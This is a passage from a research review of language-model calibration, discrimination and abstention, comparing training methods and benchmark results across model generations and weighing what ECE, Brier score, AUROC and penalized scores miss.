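RLCR has worked for other researchers, though less completely. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics datasets and eight others.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
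|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

After RLCR, the model still used only a few confidence values, most of them high. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Before training, fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 0.5. They prove that the pressure to use a value is proportional to how often the model already produces it, so a value that appears once in 1,000 answers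 gets at most a thousandth of the full pressure, however good it would be.

CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, fine-tunes the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right and the outcome of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On its own, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on the non-mathematical sets, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. A developer who tracked only ECE would have missed this loss of discrimination. The evidence on how RLCR affects discrimination is inconsistent, since the paper's training curve shows no rise in AUROC but its test results show a clear one.

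*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several runs that trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with an RLCR-style reward, none of which moved the model's stated confidence. In the longest, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE therefore followed accuracy, and was 0.22 when accuracy was lowest and 0.12 when it was highest. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't refute RLCR, but a model stuck on a few high values is what Wang, Luo and colleagues would predict. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to give training more information by also using the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

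### Does reasoning improve confidence?

Two studies from 2025 seem to have conflicting findings on whether models that reason at length express their confidence better.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4. Lower accuracy should make an overconfident model's ECE worse, but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than GLM-4 (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

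Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to behaviour such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and worsened when they removed these steps. Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included examples of this behaviour.

The three exceptions were all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned. It is still real discrimination, but it would disappear on open-ended questions.

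In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of test. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the confidence level that the scientists had attached to each, and asked models to guess it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as the limit on its reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens. Its accuracy at guessing the level rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

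That experiment shows that a model can exaggerate how sure experts are, and that more reasoning can make this worse. It doesn't measure calibration as defined here, because the model never states how likely its own answer is to be right. The comparisons also differ, since Yoon and colleagues mostly compared different models, while Lacombe and colleagues gave one model more or less time. Both findings can therefore be true.

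More direct evidence is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues, in which reasoning models could become more overconfident with deeper reasoning but could also improve by examining their own reasoning. When Yang and colleagues matched their comparisons on accuracy, many rankings of more against less thinking reversed. Reasoning can turn up grounds for doubt, but whether a model's stated confidence reflects them depends on its training and the prompt.

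### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Evidence on abstention is less favourable to reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A second language model classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and counts a request for clarification as abstaining. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

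Reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of these questions, on average, than the models they were built from. This figure comes from only two pairs, DeepSeek R1 Distill against Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 against Qwen2.5 32B. A separate test of Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence about right-or-wrong rewards, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example replies and preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), reduced abstention.

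Giving s1.1 more time to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Model size made almost no difference to abstention, and the relation between accuracy and abstention varied between datasets. More accurate models abstained more on incomplete mathematics problems but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

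The models often seem to detect the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. The weakness is therefore at least partly in the decision to answer, which neither ECE nor AUROC would detect.

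*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) later tested six pairs of models. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of reasoning models. The gap between the two skills overstates how much abstention worsened, because it is partly due to the reasoning models answering better. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept reasoning.

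Tsvilodub and colleagues used this to design a reward that penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has settled whether information is missing. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, while preserving the ability to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewards abstention directly, with a credit for "I don't know" that varies between 0.2 and 0.8 and a sentence in the prompt indicating the stakes. Its test questions include answerable ones, so a model that always declined would not score well.

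## What successive model generations show

Training doesn't necessarily make accuracy and confidence diverge, but it can, so finding out what happened in released models requires testing several generations under the same rules. The longest such record covers abstention and goes back to November 2025. Three 2026 studies of stated confidence each cover 15 or 20 models of different ages.

### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

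AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. Its 6,000 factual questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has one short, exact answer. Models can't search the web or use other tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told every model to make clear when it didn't know, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so it is only partly an open rubric.

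A second language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partly correct reply is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. An "I don't know" followed by two possible answers counts as not attempted, so a hedged guess is not penalized.

Let R, P, W and D be the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers, and N their total. The three measures are:

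Accuracy = R / N

Hallucination rate = W / (P + W + D)

Net score = 100 × (R − W) / N

Jackson and colleagues call the net score the Omniscience Index. It takes off one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty L = 1 with its cut-off of 0.5. With all shares in percent, it can also be written as:

Net score = 2 × accuracy + share declined or partly right − 100

Net score therefore rises by two points when 1% of the questions move from wrong to right, but by only one point when they move from wrong to declined.

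### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the best net score, 4.8, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also had net scores above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard on accuracy with 57%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 56%. Its net score was 20, and the 37-point difference between its accuracy and net score is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It did not answer 43% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate was 37 / 43, or about 86%. By mid-September, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67% and had a net score of 43.

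| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

(The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the published figures by arithmetic, as do GPT-5's net score and the last two hallucination rates. They can be off by a point or so, and the last two rates by a few points.)

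GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers across all 6,000 questions, about 2,220 compared with about 2,960. The two Anthropic models show the same pattern more strongly. The hallucination rate rose from 48% in the older model to about 73% in the newer one, while wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions.

### Why the rate can rise while errors fall

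The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it covers fewer questions as accuracy rises. GPT-5's rate describes 61% of the questions, and GPT-5.5's describes a different and probably harder 43%.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, because the rate excludes correct answers. If a new version learns the answers to 20 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes, it gets 60 right, makes the same 30 errors and declines 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 75%. If it had instead learned 20 of the answers that the old version got wrong, the rate would have fallen to 25%. The rate therefore depends on which questions the model learns, even if its behaviour on all the others stays the same.

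GPT-5.5 still abstains poorly. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about six times in seven, despite instructions to the contrary. Its 30-point gain in net score over GPT-5 came entirely from higher accuracy. Under the net score formula, the 18-point rise in accuracy adds 36 points, and the six-point fall in the share of declined or partly right answers subtracts six. Fable 5.1's gain over Claude 4.1 Opus splits the same way, with accuracy adding 62 points and fewer declined or partly right answers subtracting 24.

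The hallucination rate alone is also a poor basis for a ranking. A model can get a rate of zero by declining every question, and MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard in September, at 1%. Among larger models, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% at launch, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly and its net score was about −6.

### Developers that changed course

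Elsewhere, newer models did abstain more, and an accuracy ranking would have missed it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best net score in April 2026, 33, with accuracy no higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 56%, so it was wrong on at most about 23% of questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 20 or less, so it was wrong on at least 36%. Between the two versions, Google removed a large share of the errors without raising accuracy.

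xAI's models went further in the same direction. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% at launch. In April, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 17%. Its net score was no higher than 20, and with so low a rate that is possible only if its accuracy was about 32% or less, compared with 39% for Grok 4. On an accuracy leaderboard the newer model would be a regression. But it gave wrong answers to at most 17% of the questions, and Grok 4 to 39%.

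The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell later. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score in September, 44, with an accuracy of at most 65%. It therefore answered at most about 22% of questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was at most about 64%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that models had come to answer too easily and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it because the questions changed, not because the models got worse, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Because the shift varies by model, no fixed correction can join the two series, and a new model's score on version 1.1 can't be compared with GPT-5's from 2025.

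In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) had a different leader on each measure. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies an accuracy of about 59%.

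| Model, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 is nine points more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers, so Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher at any penalty above about 0.54 points per wrong answer. The same reversal occurs between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are two of the strongest models available. Gemini 4 Argon was wrong even less often, on only 2% to 4% of all questions. Its net score was no higher than 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%.

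With 3,000 questions, the 95% interval from sampling error on Fable 5.1's net score is about three points either way. The two-point gap between it and Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is too large to be. The 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 scored almost the same on public and private questions, so there is little sign that developers trained on the public ones.

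The way the questions were made gives other reasons for caution about the series. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated and revised the original questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour or handicap the GPT family. They also filtered the questions by difficulty using models available in 2025. This tends to keep questions that those models happened to miss, which could make later models look slightly better by comparison.

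Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The hypothetical model that learned the answers to 20 questions it used to decline would gain 2 index points from accuracy and lose 1.25 from its higher hallucination rate, although it made no new errors.

### Stated confidence in agents

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers, but not how confident it is. The widest comparison of confidence across generations is the study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues, which covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

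The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times. After finishing, it saw the record of its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration by ECE and discrimination by AUROC.

Recent models were better calibrated, the Claude models most of all. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. Discrimination stalled on GAIA but generally improved on τ-bench.

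The τ-bench results are weaker than this summary suggests. All the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, and only by a modest amount. Rabanser and colleagues also plotted how accuracy changes when an agent keeps only its most confident answers. For most models on τ-bench, this was no better than discarding answers at random, so their confidence would be little help in deciding which refunds to check. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to pick out their failures.

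Accuracy rose over the same two years, which alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. Rabanser and colleagues did not match the models on accuracy, so higher accuracy probably accounts for some of the improvement in calibration. Opus 4.7's underconfidence is harder to explain this way. A model that kept stating near-certainty could be underconfident only if it almost never failed, so Opus 4.7's stated confidence must have fallen too.

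Their combined "predictability" score has the same problem. It is one minus the Brier score, so once accuracy is above 50%, any further gain in accuracy raises it even if calibration and resolution stay the same.

Accuracy could also explain part of the stagnation on GAIA, this time by lowering AUROC. AUROC can fall without any loss of self-knowledge if newer models no longer make the mistakes that were easiest to recognize. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, that τ-bench has a narrow set of actions and a simulated customer whose reactions hint at success, while the open web gives an agent fewer clues. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by comparing model generations on the same failures.

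### Small samples and tied scores

Twenty-six tasks are too few to measure discrimination precisely. If an agent solves 20 of them and fails six, the 95% interval around a true AUROC of 0.7 is about ±0.2. For an agent that solves 110 of the 165 GAIA tasks, it is about ±0.08. Running each task five times helps only somewhat, because the runs repeat the same tasks. The small sample also inflates measured calibration error. At 70% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated agent with 26 answers spread over five bins would have an ECE of about 0.16 by chance.

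A trend across 15 models is more convincing than a comparison of any two, but all 15 were tested on the same 26 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could shift the whole trend.

The treatment of ties may matter too. Rabanser and colleagues define AUROC as the share of pairs in which the success has higher confidence than the failure, and their formula gives no credit for ties. With this formula, the older model in the running example would score 0.66 instead of 0.81, and the newer one 0.29 instead of 0.60. A model that gave the same confidence every time would score 0 instead of 0.5. If their code follows the formula, a new model could appear to lose discrimination just because its confidence values are rounder and tie more often.

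### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Earlier work by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, such as a wrong expected result or an ambiguous request, which is why Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26. They also ran the comparison on all 50. On the clean tasks, predictability was better for almost every agent, and calibration gained most.

The reason is simple. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident about it looks overconfident if the key marks the solution as a failure. (The clean set also differs in its tasks, and accuracy rose on it, so the keys may not account for the whole change.)

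Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the results of better models more. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, the rate estimated for SimpleQA, and every right answer to those questions is marked as an error. A model that is right 60% of the time has 40 real errors per 100 questions and about two false ones. A model that is right 95% of the time has five real errors and about three false ones, so more than a third of its apparent errors are right answers, many of them given with justified high confidence. These false errors lower its measured discrimination as well as its calibration. The benchmark could therefore account for part of the apparent stall in the newest models, and correcting the keys is the only way to find out how much.

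### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoided public questions by writing 200 new multiple-choice ones and keeping them private. A quarter concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and another ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last 50 are unknowable, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt explains that a confidence of 25 means a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times.

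The main score is the Brier score. The table also includes the uncertainty term and the Brier skill score, both calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score. A skill score of 0 means a model did no better than if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty term | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
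| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
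| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score, for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate, so its uncertainty term is smaller. Its confidence brings its Brier score 0.040 below that term, while Opus 4.6's confidence brings its Brier score 0.079 below its uncertainty term. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, but GPT-5 at its standard setting has a marginally lower ECE (0.067).

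The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, ranks just behind the two leaders on the Brier score and ahead of every model on skill. However, a single person is a weak baseline.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five models did worse than random guessing, which has a Brier score of 0.1875 when the guesser states 25%. That comparison is unfair to the models. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time has a smaller uncertainty term than a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Measured against their own accuracy, two of the five, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat the constant forecast, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matches it.

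The Claude models give the best evidence of progress that accuracy doesn't explain. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, but its Brier score was better, at 0.145 compared with 0.183. Opus 4.5 had a worse ECE than Opus 4.1 but higher skill, which suggests better discrimination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved greatly on 2.5 Pro, but the newer Flash-Lite had the worst score of all the models. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model with no predecessor in the test, so its score is better evidence about the effect of model size than about progress between generations.

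Refusals make these scores harder to interpret. When a model declined or gave no readable answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues assigned it a random option with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have improved the scores of models that decline the hardest questions. But most refusals were about copyright, with some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declining to reproduce words from books. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. The rule scores these copyright refusals as well-calibrated guesses, with an average penalty of about 0.19 per question, far less than the penalty for a confident error. The published response counts exclude refusals, so it is unclear whether the averages include them.

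With 200 questions, gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between Brier scores mean little. The study's error margins reflect only how much a model's scores varied between its three runs, not how much they would vary with a different set of questions.

### Shared knowledge of what is hard

A model can discriminate between its right and wrong answers in two ways. It may recognize questions that are hard for any language model, or it may know something about its own particular gaps. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for the second kind in 20 models, from the generation of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (They use "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination.)

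Researchers asked each model whether it could solve a problem, yes or no, before it tried, using problems from six benchmarks of general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared the models in pairs to see whether a model that said yes did better than one that said no. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence makes no difference. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, a reading test that they turned into a knowledge test by removing the passages, and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

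Even these small correlations vanished among models of similar accuracy, except on another mathematics benchmark, where the average was 0.072. The effect there came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, which is a sensible way to answer but tests the skill instead of judging it.

Models mostly agreed on which factual questions were hard, but differed in how readily they answered yes. For one or two models on each benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. In six of seven cases, the average opinion of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 using the average opinion and 0.63 using GPT-4o's own replies.

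The result rests on yes-or-no predictions made before the attempt, which contain less information than percentages given after it. The study also doesn't show that confidence is useless, since a user of a single model benefits from a warning that a question is hard, even if other models find it hard too. The finding matters more for systems that send each question to whichever model is most confident. It also suggests why discrimination might not grow with accuracy, since a general sense of difficulty helps least on the questions where capable models disagree. On SQuAD, the correlation between shared confidence and shared performance fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting dropped the questions on which nearly all models agreed.

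### What rose, what stalled and what depends on the developer

As accuracy rose, net score rose and the number of wrong answers fell. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models compared above, accuracy accounts for the whole gain in net score up to GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1. Calibration also improved, partly as a side effect of higher accuracy, but the Sonnet models and the underconfidence of Opus 4.7 show that stated confidence has changed too.

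Discrimination is the quality that has improved least over two years. It stalled on GAIA and remains near chance for most agents on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, which summarize the agent study, suggest that developers don't yet train for it. Discrimination improved in the Claude results on ConfidenceBench, so the stall isn't universal. The evidence for a stall is strongest on long, open-ended tasks, where small samples and faulty answer keys also make discrimination hardest to measure.

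How readily a model abstains depends mainly on its developer. In the first results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less, and the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers' records also change quickly. Anthropic had the three lowest hallucination rates in those first results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Google had the two lowest rates, and Anthropic's most accurate model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

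## Which metrics would show the split on a leaderboard

An accuracy column would not have shown most of these changes. Extra columns could, but ECE, one of the most popular choices, can rank a model with useless confidence first. A third model in the running example shows how. Like the newer model, it gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but it states a confidence of 0.70 for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated | AUROC | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
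|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.81 | 40 | 30 |
| Newer | 70% | 0.23 | 0.2565 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 40 | −20 |
| Always states 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 40 | 0 |

(In the last two columns, each model answers only when its stated confidence is above the cut-off.)

The older model comes last on accuracy, but it comes first or ties for first in every other column. The third model has no discrimination, yet it ties for first on accuracy, ECE and the score at L = 1. It also beats the newer model on the Brier score and the score at L = 3, because the newer model loses more through overconfidence than it gains from its slight discrimination. The newer model ranks above the third only on AUROC and the recalibrated Brier score.

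If the third model improved to 85 correct answers and always stated 0.85, it would beat the older model on the Brier score (0.1275, with or without recalibration) and at both penalties (70 and 40 points), although its AUROC would still be 0.5.

### What each column misses

| Column | What it doesn't show | How to improve it without a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Confidence, and the harm from wrong answers | Guess instead of declining |
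| ECE | Discrimination | State the expected accuracy for every answer |
| Brier score | Whether a difference comes from calibration, discrimination or accuracy | Answer with nonsense and state confidence 0 |
| Recalibrated Brier score | How misleading the stated confidence is | The same |
| AUROC | The scale of the confidence and the number of errors | Answer some questions with nonsense and state confidence 0 |
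| Score at one penalty | What happens at other penalties | Decline everything, if most models score below zero |

A model can lower its ECE by discarding information. For example, the earlier model with 100 well-calibrated confidences near 0.7 had an expected ECE of about 0.12 by chance. Rounding them all to 0.7 would put every answer in one bin and lower the expected ECE to about 0.04. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that all earlier calibration measures have this weakness, because a forecaster who always states the overall frequency gets a lower error than an honest one.

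A model can get a good ECE by accident. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models how many species various groups of birds contain. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its confidence hardly varied and happened to match its accuracy.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that every benchmark result include a calibration score and that major leaderboards add a column for it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard already ranks models by accuracy and lists each model's calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, beside it. The second and third models have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain that gap, so the column reveals a real difference between the models. But it doesn't show whether the second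 model can tell which of its answers are wrong, because a model with the same accuracy that stated about 66% confidence in every answer would have the same calibration error.

A model can improve its Brier score and AUROC by making deliberate errors. Suppose the third model answers 20 random questions with nonsense and states confidence 0 for each. It loses 14 right answers on average, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 56%. But its Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.168 and its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73, while its ECE stays at 0. The accuracy column would show the drop, which is one reason to keep that column on the leaderboard.

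A model that declines every question scores 0 whatever the penalty per wrong answer, which would have been enough for fourth place when AA-Omniscience launched. A model that answers questions also scores 0 if the penalty equals its number of right answers divided by its number of wrong ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports ratios from 0.73 to 1.17 for four models. When the paper rescored published results at different penalties, eight pairs of models changed places at penalties below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty of 0.83.

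Penalised scores also depend on what counts as declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents on tasks they should not carry out. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent took no critical action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong, which the benchmark scores as a failure. Giving silent runs full credit would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points and noticeably reorder the ranking. The benchmark's designers withhold that credit because a silent agent gives the user nothing to act on.

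### The recalibration test

An evaluator who has stored each answer's confidence and outcome can calculate the recalibrated Brier score without running the model again.

1. Divide the questions into ten parts.
2. On nine of them, fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that are right. The curve must never fall as confidence rises.
3. Apply the curve to the tenth part, and repeat until every part has had a turn.
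4. Compare the new Brier score with the original one, and with the score of a constant equal to the overall accuracy.

Because the curve never falls, it can't rank an answer above one that originally had higher confidence, so the test doesn't create discrimination. CORP produces a suitable curve. Another common choice is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by one number and adds a second. For the newer model, multiplying by 0.91 and subtracting 1.58 changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and one of 0.85 to 0.50.

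The improvement from applying the curve measures miscalibration that a user could repair. The remaining score measures missing discrimination, since a model whose confidence separated every right answer from every wrong one would reach 0. The newer model improves from 0.2565 to 0.200, while the third doesn't improve.

### Two late-2026 studies

Two recent studies applied Murphy's decomposition to competing sources of confidence. In both, ECE gave a poor idea of which source was most useful.

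The October study, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found nearly equal ECEs for its three sources, but on partly different questions. It therefore compared the sources again on the 842 questions that had all three. Small Qwen2.5 models answered these questions and got 28% right.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
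|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE ranks the three sources in the opposite order from resolution. Compared with stated confidence, agreement is worse calibrated by 0.006 in Brier score units, but its resolution is higher by 0.032, or about twice as high. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. These figures include a recalibration for each combination of model and question set, so some of the resolution may come from differences in accuracy between the combinations.

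In the November study, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) examined how many answers can skip human review. They collected 10,705 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD with its passages included, and 81% of the answers were right. The table shows five of the eight confidence scores they compared, plus a constant equal to the overall accuracy. The last column gives the largest share of answers that a cut-off could accept while keeping the accepted answers 95% accurate.

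| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated | AUROC | Can skip review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| The same model as a judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
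| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0% |

(Laya is a separate model that returns a probability for a fixed type of question instead of writing text.)

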